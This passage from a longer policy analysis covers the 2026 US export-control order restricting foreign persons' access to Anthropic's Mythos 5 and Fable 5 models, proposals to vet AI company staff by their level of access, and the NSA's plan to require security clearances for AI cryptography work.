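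It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that they thought it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on a large number of such answers, a practice called distillation. The article argues that this reply would probably fail, because export law does not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source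 code from it.

These objections are stronger for customers than for staff. An engineer who works directly with the weights handles the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review accepts that access to weights is probably a release. A future order limited to foreign employees who handle weights would therefore have a firmer legal basis on this point than the June letter.

### "Foreign person" and "foreign national"

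Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which has a fixed meaning in export law, but Anthropic's statement described an order to suspend access by "any foreign national", including "foreign national Anthropic employees". Many news reports adopted the company's wording, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, quotes it as if it came from the directive.

The difference matters most to green card holders, who are foreign nationals in ordinary English but not foreign persons under export law. Under Lutnick's wording, a Chinese citizen with a green card could keep using Mythos 5 at Anthropic's San Francisco office, while a Canadian colleague on a work visa could not. Under Anthropic's wording, both would lose access.

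The National (2026) reported that employees in the United States on work visas could not use the models, which fits the narrower legal meaning. Anthropic's statement does not show whether the company also locked out permanent residents as a precaution.

Lutnick's order also restricted use by location. Because it covered exports "to any destination worldwide", an American employee who used the model while visiting Chengdu or Toronto would apparently have needed a license too.

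### Why Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone

Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign persons. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not whether the user has an American passport or a green card. The company concluded that it could not build a way to check this at short notice. According to NDTV's summary of a New York Times report, executives had less than 90 minutes to remove the models. Facing possible criminal penalties for every mistake, Anthropic disabled both models worldwide that evening.

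Some officials may have wanted Anthropic to take the models down. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told The Information that cutting off every foreigner was a large legal leap, but one he thought officials had to make if they wanted that outcome. The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. If that was the aim, nationality was a convenient legal means of recalling a product, and the order affected foreign employees although it was meant for customers.

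Little is public about how those employees spent the following weeks. Just Security confirms that Anthropic kept its foreign-person employees from using the two models. NDTV describes confusion inside the company, where managers' explanations changed several times and one worker asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Public accounts don't show how many employees lost access, which projects stopped, whether managers moved people to other work, or whether American colleagues kept using the models internally. It is also unclear whether foreign engineers had to stop working on the weights and code or only stop using the finished models.

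Visa data give a rough idea of the numbers. The government approved 219 people for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, to work at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). That figure leaves out people on other visas and staff abroad, and includes any who have since left or obtained green cards.

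Other companies saw that they could face the same order. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that such a rule, as a general policy, might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). But OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told employees not to coordinate a response with Anthropic or other laboratories, because antitrust law applied.

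### How the controls ended

Pressure on the Commerce Department grew quickly. By June 15 at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics had written to Lutnick with concerns. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) lists 12 questions that two Democratic and two Republican House members sent him on June 18. The members asked what evidence he had, whether rival models had the same abilities, who could restore access and by what criteria, and whether other companies would receive such letters. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

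Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to its "foreign national employees", or to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had built for the public, remained for another four days, so foreign engineers at the company could legally use only the more capable Mythos 5 during that time.

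On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls. Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other commitments, to look actively for security problems and address them, according to the German broadcaster DW. Customers began to regain access on July 1, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

| Who needed a license to use the models | June 12 to 26 | June 26 to 30 | After June 30 |
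|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens and green card holders in the United States | Neither model | Neither model | Neither model |
| Anthropic employees on work visas | Both models | Fable 5 only | Neither model |
| Foreign employees of approved organizations | Both models | Fable 5 only | Neither model |
| Other foreign users | Both models | Both models | Neither model |

Lutnick lifted the controls but kept the power to impose new ones. In his June 26 letter, he reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed that no other agencies had formally reviewed the June order and said no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Just Security points out that the government could take similar action against any company's next model. The controls lasted only 18 days, so they ended before any court had decided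 whether using a model counts as exporting it.

Anthropic still treats its foreign staff as a political risk. In its October 2026 filing for a public share offering, the company warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Such filings list many remote risks, but this one was plausible after the June order.

### The case for a rule based on nationality

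Speed is the most obvious advantage. A background investigation takes weeks or months, but an American employer already has documents on every employee's right to work and can sort its staff by legal status in a day. If officials learn that a model is dangerous, they can shut out one group the same day.

The rule is also simple to apply. A company does not need intelligence files, polygraphs or judgments of employees' character, and an auditor can easily check compliance. The June order proved unworkable because it covered customers whose nationality Anthropic did not know, a problem that a rule for employees alone would avoid.

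The most serious argument is that a foreign government can put pressure on employees through their relatives. A Chinese researcher in California may be loyal to her employer and still have parents in Chengdu whom the police there can threaten. Checks on past conduct are poorly suited to finding this risk, because she has done nothing wrong and may not know herself how she would respond to such a threat. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Information that the government was especially concerned about Chinese citizens who work on frontier models.

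### The case against it

A threat of this kind depends on where a person's relatives live, which citizenship indicates only roughly. The June order did not apply to a naturalized American with parents in Chengdu or a Chinese citizen with a green card, but it shut out a Canadian whose whole family lives in Toronto. A rule limited to citizens of a few rival states would fit the argument better, though it would still miss everyone who had become an American citizen. The clearance system avoids this gap because its investigators also ask citizens about their foreign relatives.

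Access under a nationality rule also doesn't depend on what people do. An American who is deep in debt and copies files at night would keep access, while a Briton with ten years of careful work would lose it. Unlike a clearance holder, an employee under such a rule can't improve her standing by reporting a suspicious approach or cutting a risky tie. A foreign engineer who wants to keep her job can only change her legal status, which can take years.

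Companies would also lose staff. Just Security argues that such a rule would push researchers abroad, with China as the main alternative destination. This could defeat the rule's purpose, since a researcher who leaves for a Chinese company takes the training methods she remembers. It is uncertain how many would leave, but a short suspension like the one in June probably drives away fewer people than a permanent ban.

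In June 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, posted that basic security should come first, and Susan Zhang, an AI researcher, posted that limits based on nationality were discriminatory. Brundage's view fits RAND's warning against relying on one kind of defense, since a company that removed every visa holder would still be vulnerable to hackers.

Zhang's objection has some support in American law, though less for the people whom the June order affected. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing, but it protects roughly the people whom export law does not count as foreign persons. A company that kept green card holders out of jobs because it misread "foreign person" as "foreign national" could face a legal claim. An engineer on a work visa has much less protection, particularly where the government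 has ordered the exclusion. The moral objection that the rule treats people as suspects because of their birthplace or citizenship applies just as strongly to her.

A nationality rule is easiest to justify in the first days of an emergency, before the government has had time to examine individuals, and becomes harder to justify with each week that passes. Even as an emergency measure against disloyal staff, the June order is a doubtful example to follow. Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again after two weeks because he was satisfied with the safeguards, and Axios reported no check on any individual employee.

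## Vetting staff by their access instead of their nationality

In July 2026, Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute and Tim Schnabel proposed an alternative to orders like the one of June 12. They argued in Just Security that a company should match its checks to the harm an employee could do with the access the job gives, then decide based on the employee's contacts and conduct. Nationality would be decisive only where export law requires it.

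Their argument starts from the law on deemed exports. The Commerce Department has dropped the license requirement for Anthropic's two models, but Khawam and Schnabel think that some of a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. Suppose a scientist tests an unreleased model by asking it for help with a chemical weapon. Most of the answer will probably repeat textbooks, and export law does not control published information. But if one paragraph goes beyond published information and describes something on the government's control lists, the company has released controlled technology to whoever reads the screen. If the reader is a foreign person, the company may have unintentionally made an illegal export. They claim this only for some answers, and lawyers would have to judge each one.

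### What a technology control plan contains

Chip makers, aircraft manufacturers, defense contractors and research universities have written technology control plans for decades to handle deemed exports. According to Khawam and Schnabel, the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS, looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. At an aircraft company, a senior executive might sign the plan and have the engineers on a controlled engine work behind a locked door. The company would keep the drawings on a server that only listed employees can open, teach those employees the rules, and check every year that the list is still right.

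Information security needs the most adaptation at an AI company. The aircraft company's secrets are in files, so it can learn most of what it needs to know from a log of who opened which file. A model produces new information on request, so knowing who opened it gives a company little idea of what that person learned. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want companies to record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. These records would discourage misuse, help a company find violations, and give it evidence if it chose to report one to the government, which usually reduces the penalty. But they would also collect the most dangerous answers in one place, so the company would have to guard them about as carefully as the model.

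### The "substantive contacts" test

For the screening itself, Khawam and Schnabel point to section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting weapons and military technical data. The section was written for foreign companies that have lawfully received American technical data. It lets a British aerospace firm, for example, share the data with employees from third countries without seeking US approval for each one, if the employees hold a British security clearance or the firm screens them for "substantive contacts" with countries to which the United States bars arms exports, such as China, Russia and Iran.

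Substantive contacts include regular travel to one of those countries, recent or continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business relationships there, a home there, a salary from it, continued allegiance to it, and any other behavior that suggests the employee might pass the data on. Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but an employee with substantive contacts is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. The employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the firm must keep its screening records for five years.

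An American AI company could copy this test, but it would not get the permission to share that a British firm can get by using the test under section 126.18, because that exemption covers only transfers to and within foreign organizations.

The test is also vague on the points where AI researchers most need clarity. The regulation does not say how many trips are "regular", though by the ordinary meaning of the word, a researcher who visits her parents in Chengdu every Lunar New Year travels there regularly. Read literally, contact with "nationals" could include a weekly call to her mother or lunch with a Chinese colleague in San Francisco. An employer that applied the wording strictly would find substantive contacts for almost every Chinese-born employee with living relatives, so the test would work much like a nationality rule.

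When applied with more judgment, the test finds people whom a nationality rule misses, such as an Italian engineer paid to advise a company in Shanghai. An employee can also improve her standing under the test by giving up such a fee or selling an apartment abroad. Family ties are harder to give up, and a fair test would have to treat a visit to parents differently from a paid visit to a state laboratory.

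A company that adopts the Section 126.18 test has to count employees' trips, so it must repeatedly ask them where they have been. The test therefore amounts to foreign-travel reporting for the staff it covers, although Section 126.18 does not forbid travel or require employees to announce it in advance.

### Three employees

The US government already grades its positions by the damage their holders could do, and investigates people accordingly. Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to do the same, using three levels.

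The first example is a Chinese citizen on a work visa who writes billing software with ordinary tools. The company confirms her legal status and checks her name against the government's lists of sanctioned and restricted persons. It does not ask about her holidays in China. The June order barred employees like her from two models, although they had no access to the weights of either.

Khawam and Schnabel put people who query unreleased models at the middle level, so her level would change if the company gave its engineers an unreleased model to write code with. At a company where everyone uses the next model before its release, that level could include most of the technical staff. Much of the scheme's cost depends on which staff companies count as querying unreleased models.

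The second employee is a virologist who tests whether unreleased models could help someone make a biological weapon. He was born in Shanghai, became a Canadian citizen, and works in California on a visa. Suppose the company reviews his substantive contacts and finds only a yearly visit to his parents. A sensible reviewer might clear him for the work and ask him to leave his laptop at home when he travels.

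Export law may still keep him out. The Commerce Department treats him as Canadian, but the State Department counts every citizenship a foreign person has ever held. If the model gave him military technical data, the company would have exported it to China as well as Canada, and the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for China. The company cannot know which department's rules will cover an answer before he types the question. Khawam and Schnabel acknowledge this problem for Chinese nationals and conclude that companies would probably have to exclude some employees from work meant to draw weapons information out of a model, though not from using models in general. By the same reasoning, the virologist would lose his job as a tester even if the review of his contacts went well. If he had a green card, he would not be a foreign person, and neither department's rules would bar him.

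The third employee can copy model weights from one computing cluster to another. She was born in Ohio and has no relatives abroad, so export law doesn't restrict her access and a nationality rule would clear her without any checks. Khawam and Schnabel would reserve the strictest checks for people who can copy weights or switch off a model's safeguards. The company would give them a detailed questionnaire, monitor them continuously, and weigh factors from SEAD 4 such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. If the engineer had $200,000 in gambling debts, the company could move her to a role without access to the weights until she had the debts under control.

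Her case shows the main advantage of grading staff by access, which a company gains only if it vets Americans too. Khawam and Schnabel write mostly about foreign-person employees and never say outright that citizens in the same job must pass the same checks, but their reasoning requires it, because stolen weights do the same harm whoever steals them.

The levels are also better suited to protecting model weights than knowledge. A researcher who designs training methods may be unable to move weights or disable safeguards, yet what she knows could save a rival years of work. Khawam and Schnabel list source code among the things that need protection but do not assign a level to people who know the methods. Putting these people at the top level would address this, but it would extend the check from a few engineers to much of the research department.

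### When an employee still needs a license

Vetting does not replace a license where export law requires one. Khawam and Schnabel explain that each deemed-export application covers a single foreign person and includes a resume, which officials read for signs that the person might pass the technology on. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work until BIS approves the application, and BIS can require the company to follow its technology control plan as a condition of approval. Officials normally have 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, but time spent waiting for information may not count.

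Nationality matters a great deal at this stage because existing exceptions let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a license. Chinese nationals have no comparable exception, although Khawam and Schnabel describe China as the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. A German evaluator could therefore start work at once while a Chinese colleague with the same job and an equally clean record waits months for an answer.

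Khawam and Schnabel reply that a good plan limits this problem to a few roles. That is plausible as long as the government controls only particular kinds of information. If it again controlled access to a model itself, as it did in June, every foreign person who used the model at work would need a license, and a large company might have to file hundreds of applications. Careful vetting could support those applications, but the company would still have to file them. This is why Khawam and Schnabel also want the government to publish a clear framework for foreign employees' access, so that companies don't have to guess the rules from letters sent to a competitor.

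### The government's offer to help

A company that vets its own staff without access to intelligence files may hire someone the FBI has suspected for years. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) offers a possible solution. President Trump signed it on June 5, a week before the letter to Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

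The memorandum gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, or until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", along with sharing intelligence about threats, joint security exercises and better protection for data centers. IFP (2025), a Washington think tank, had already asked the government in a filing to help the builders and operators of advanced AI data centers with personnel screening, among other things.

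The words "willing" and "may" make the offer optional on both sides. No company has to accept help, and the agencies could meet the October deadline with partnerships that involved no vetting. The memorandum does not define vetting or specify which employees officials would examine, which records they could search, whether the employees would have to consent, or how much the company would learn. It also calls for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues within 90 days, so some of these details may be in a document that the employees concerned cannot read.

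By early December 2026, no agency or company had announced vetting anyone under the memorandum. This is only weak evidence that no vetting had happened, because the administration has kept related work quiet. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary program for testing models. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models. Both concern the testing and release of models, not the vetting of people, but officials would probably be just as reticent with an employee who asked whether they had looked into her past.

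The agencies may also lack the people to do the work well. The Pentagon already checks professors whose research it funds for ties to China. After a watchdog criticized those checks as understaffed, the department turned to AI for help (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*). Experts warned that the software confused different kinds of research partnership, and that this could hide real espionage unless humans made the final judgment. The same kind of mistake could also make an innocent researcher lose their job.

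### California's law on investigative reports

State law restricts how a company can vet staff without the government. Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate a person's character, reputation or way of life. Khawam and Schnabel write that the employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report.

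Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can stop companies from checking applicants for foreign influence. He testified that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." He has a point, because if investigators report that an applicant's former professor recruits for Chinese intelligence, an applicant who really is an agent would learn from a copy what they know and perhaps how they learned it.

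Even so, the law is a smaller obstacle than the testimony suggests. Its main duties fall on employers that buy reports from outside firms, so a large AI company can avoid many of them by employing its own investigators, although it must still share copies of certain public records it collects. An employer also does not need to give notice or get permission when it commissions a report because it suspects an employee of misconduct. The law restricts routine checks most, and the people checked, whom nobody suspects, most need a chance to correct mistakes. Background reports mix up people who share a name, which is a particular danger for applicants with common Chinese surnames. An applicant who sees the report can point out the error.

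### Federal bans on discrimination

Khawam and Schnabel discuss state procedure at some length but not the federal laws against discrimination, which may prove the harder obstacle.

The Immigration and Nationality Act bans employers from discriminating by citizenship status, though it leaves visa holders largely unprotected. It makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the discrimination. A company's own plan does not qualify. Even the simple status check at the lowest level can go wrong. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had combined its export-control checks with its right-to-work checks and unnecessarily required green card holders to show foreign passports. An AI company can avoid this mistake by keeping the two checks separate and asking every new employee the same questions.

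Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, including against visa holders, but it allows some rules about citizenship. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an employer could refuse to hire noncitizens unless the refusal had the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. The substantive contacts test is open to challenge because of its effect. It does not consider birthplace, but it would count against far more employees from Chinese, Russian and Iranian families than from Irish ones. A company whose neutral rule has such an effect must show that the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business. It could probably show this for the few people who can move model weights, but less easily for hundreds of engineers who use an unreleased model to write code.

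Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing cases based on unequal effects since an executive order of April 2025, but employees can still sue. Moving an employee to another team may also expose the company to a lawsuit. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee who challenges a transfer under Title VII must show some harm, but not significant harm. Section 1981 of Title 42, a civil rights law, guarantees everyone an equal right to make contracts, and some federal courts have applied it to private employers that discriminate against noncitizens.

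Title VII's national security exception lets an employer reject an applicant who does not meet a security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job. A defense contractor can therefore turn away an engineer who cannot get a clearance. An AI company that vets staff under its own plan probably cannot use the exception, and NSPM-11 does not help, because it imposes no requirement on anyone's job. So a company that vets its staff voluntarily takes a greater legal risk than one that the government requires to do so.

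### Advice that an employee cannot contest

Khawam and Schnabel propose two remedies for the conflict with state law. Federal agencies could do the sensitive part of the vetting, keep the information, and send the company only a recommendation about access. Or Congress could override the procedural requirements of California's law and similar state laws, but only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

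The first remedy answers Lyons's objection, since a company cannot hand over a report it never received, but it also creates the most serious danger in the proposal. The virologist's employer might receive a single sentence advising against giving him access to unreleased models. The reason might be a cousin in the Chinese army or a mix-up with another man of the same name. The company would not know which, and it would have little reason to ask. Its executives would have to explain themselves if they rejected the advice and a theft followed, whereas following bad advice would only lose them one good tester. His manager would tell him that the team was reorganizing, so he would never learn that there was a mistake to correct.

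A clearance holder in the same position would have more protection. Executive Order 12968 entitles her to a written explanation as detailed as national security allows, a lawyer at her own expense, a chance to reply, and an appeal. NSPM-11 offers none of these and includes the standard disclaimer that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. Khawam and Schnabel don't propose an appeal either.

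In the 1950s the Defense Department revoked the clearance of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and executive at a defense contractor, partly on the word of informants whom he could not question. He lost his job and could not find comparable work. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither the President nor Congress had authorized the department to take away people's livelihoods this way. President Eisenhower responded the next year with an order that gave contractor employees hearings. An AI researcher could cite the case, but the government would answer that it had only given advice and that the company had made the decision.

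This worry is less serious as long as the advice stays with one employer and concerns one kind of access. Nobody has a right to work with model weights, and companies routinely move people between projects without explanation. If the virologist keeps his salary and gets other interesting work, he has lost much less than Greene did. But only a few companies train frontier models, and if all of them asked the same agency about the same people, one unexplained recommendation could shut a researcher out of the field.

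Officials could reduce the danger without exposing their sources by giving the employee an unclassified summary of the concern, having someone who was not involved in the original decision review it, and making the advice expire after a year unless they renewed it. Congressional preemption would take much longer but carries less risk of this kind, because legislators would have to define the jobs in public and could write an appeal into the statute.

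### Other proposals of 2026

At the end of November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argued that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. Khawam and Schnabel instead leave the company in charge of access and have the government advise companies that want advice. If Feldman and colleagues are right about who is responsible, a voluntary program is too weak, because the company with the worst security can decline to take part. Compulsory vetting would close that gap. If it were required by a statute or an executive order, it could also bring the employer within Title VII's national security exception. Officials would find it harder to describe their decisions as mere advice, and companies would have much less freedom to keep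 a researcher whom they trusted and the government did not.

OpenAI asks for something vaguer in the blueprint for federal legislation that it published on June 2, which Khan (2026) reproduces and analyzes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint calls for "cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights". This rule does not mention clearances, nationality or foreign contacts, so a company could comply with background checks and travel reports, or with only technical limits on copying. The blueprint also proposes protection from retaliation for employees who report severe risks or violations of law, which should matter to anyone who thinks a company might use a vetting decision to remove a critic.

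The 2026 bills in Congress are mainly about models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so the agency could test whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal systems. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP America AI Act proposes liability standards and outside audits, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated a draft of a broader federal framework. Mills mentions no duty to vet staff in any of these measures, though a news summary could omit a minor clause. None had reached a floor vote by late September.

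The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, may come closer to personnel rules. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and such controls often include rules on who may access sensitive systems. In December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, though neither commitment is a promise to vet staff.

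## The NSA's plan to require clearances for AI work on code-breaking

In late 2026 the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, proposed rules that could require security clearances for some AI company staff. The rules would cover cryptography, the mathematics of encrypting information and breaking that encryption. Reuters reported the plan on December 6, citing two anonymous sources, in a story that Geo News also ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

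They described three proposals. People in the AI industry would need a US clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. Commercial users would be less able to use AI models to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI code-breaking.

The agency has shared these proposals with AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether it wants formal requirements, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. Nobody has said publicly what counts as "sensitive", which could cover a handful of specialists or every mathematician who tests a new model on number theory.

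The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast released the same day that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this research. He called encryption a special case, but Reuters did not quote him on clearances.

### Pauses that the companies have not confirmed

The same sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. Three days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA also wanted the two companies to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The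 NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirmed the request but wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic neither confirm nor deny a pause. They say that while testing unreleased models, their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and promptly told the government. They do not name any algorithm and see no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks.

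Someone who read only the statement would probably conclude that the research was continuing. The companies write in the present tense that they test their models' code-breaking abilities before release, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Both accounts could still be true. A company can keep measuring whether a model can break codes after it stops trying to improve the attacks. Anthropic published papers on another branch of cryptography on November 30, during its reported pause, but it may have finished that research earlier. The companies also say they consulted officials closely about what to disclose, which might explain why they did not mention a pause.

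### Why code-breaking came first

*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) explains that public-key encryption, which protects web browsing and messaging, depends on unproven mathematical assumptions. The widely used RSA system, for example, is safe only as long as nobody finds a fast way to split a very large number into its prime factors. Anyone who finds such a method can immediately start reading other people's messages.

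An attack on a code is easier to use than most other AI secrets, because it can be a short program, whereas a stolen training method is of little use without a large computing cluster. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, the attack took only a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone who had the program could check that it worked. No deployed system used HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the result safely. Publishing a similar attack on a code in everyday use would give it to criminals and foreign spies before anyone could replace the code.

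Replacing encryption is slow. *美国国家安全局被曝要求暂停AI密码学研究* (喻, 2026) summarizes the reasons the NSA gave on December 2 for moving quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Adversaries can collect encrypted messages now and read them once they have the means. Some devices also have cryptography built into hardware that their owners may be unable to update.

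However, a real weakness may take a lot of computing power to exploit. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A rival who learned of such a method would need that computing power too. The government's warnings on December 2 were hard to reconcile, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In its own warning, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint notice from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat.

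### A team with foreign members

Suppose an AI company has six people working on code-breaking: two Americans by birth, a naturalized American from China, an Indian with a green card, and a Briton and an Israeli on work visas. The citizenship requirement would immediately exclude half the team, and the three citizens would have to wait for their clearances.

The limited access authorization would probably not help the foreign members, because its exclusions for intelligence and communications security likely cover a secret weakness in encryption. The NSA could write its own exemption, perhaps for citizens of close allies such as Britain, whose code-breakers already work with the agency. The Indian and Israeli members would be less likely to get one. Reuters expects that companies will have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for American staff.

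One of its sources raised the stranger possibility that officials might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to see it. If the Israeli on this team had found the weakness, the company could take away her files, but she would still know what she had found. She would have no clearance to lose and could resign and go home, so the rule would push her out when the government most needed her cooperation.

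The NSA would also need a legal basis. Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so a private company's mathematics does not ordinarily qualify. *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (National Research Council, 1996) explains that nuclear-weapons data are an exception because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes them secret from the moment anyone creates them. No such law covers cryptography. The agency could offer companies classified contracts, ask Congress for a statute, or rely on agreements with the companies. An export-control order like the one in June would work differently, since it would shut out the Briton and the Israeli but not the Indian with the green card.

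Oddly, SEAD 3's travel-reporting rules would cover the three cleared Americans but not the Israeli who discovered the weakness, because she would have no clearance. The Americans would have to report their trips abroad, possibly including those to Eurocrypt or Asiacrypt, two of the field's main conferences. They would also have to report a close friendship with her. Even an American who had only read her results would have to report a weekend in Toronto, while she could fly anywhere without telling the government. The company could require travel notices from her in her employment contract, but only while she worked there.

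Giving the team clearances would not be enough, because another employee might find the weakness again by asking the same unreleased model the right questions. The company would have to block such questions for everyone without a clearance, which is difficult because ordinary number theory and code-breaking use much of the same mathematics.

### Can one country keep a mathematical discovery?

The objection that the companies cite in their statement comes from Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, including time to repair systems before a weakness becomes public, but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried hard to break it and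 failed, and she sees no reason to assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

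The history of public-key encryption supports them. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, worked it out in the early 1970s and kept it secret. American academics who knew nothing of this work published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977.

A pause might also erase much of the American lead over China. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working throughout, Anthropic would have lost almost two-thirds of that lead. This calculation is rough because a country 90 days behind in general AI could be much closer, or further behind, in code-breaking.

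The best reply to Goldwasser is that a secret, to be useful, has to last only until most people have replaced the weak encryption. In the 1970s IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful technique for attacking codes, differential cryptanalysis, that outside researchers did not. The National Research Council notes that changes the NSA suggested to the Data Encryption Standard, a code for government and commercial use, appear to have strengthened it against this technique. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the method around 1990, so the secret lasted more than 15 years. AI will probably make such periods much shorter, but even six months would help. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027.

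The risk of espionage strengthens this reply. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A Chinese laboratory might take a year to find a weakness that a spy could copy in an afternoon, and each new finding gives spies more to steal.

These are good reasons to let few people see an attack that defenders have not yet fixed, but weaker reasons to stop looking for attacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in July that AI code-breaking had arrived at an ideal time, because the world was still choosing and installing its new encryption. Finding a flaw in a candidate such as HAWK is much less disruptive than finding one in a method that billions of devices already use. A clearance rule would in principle let the search continue, but would slow it if vetting took months and many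 of the best people could not apply. A time limit on secrecy for each finding would protect defenders and hinder the research less.

### The earlier dispute over academic papers

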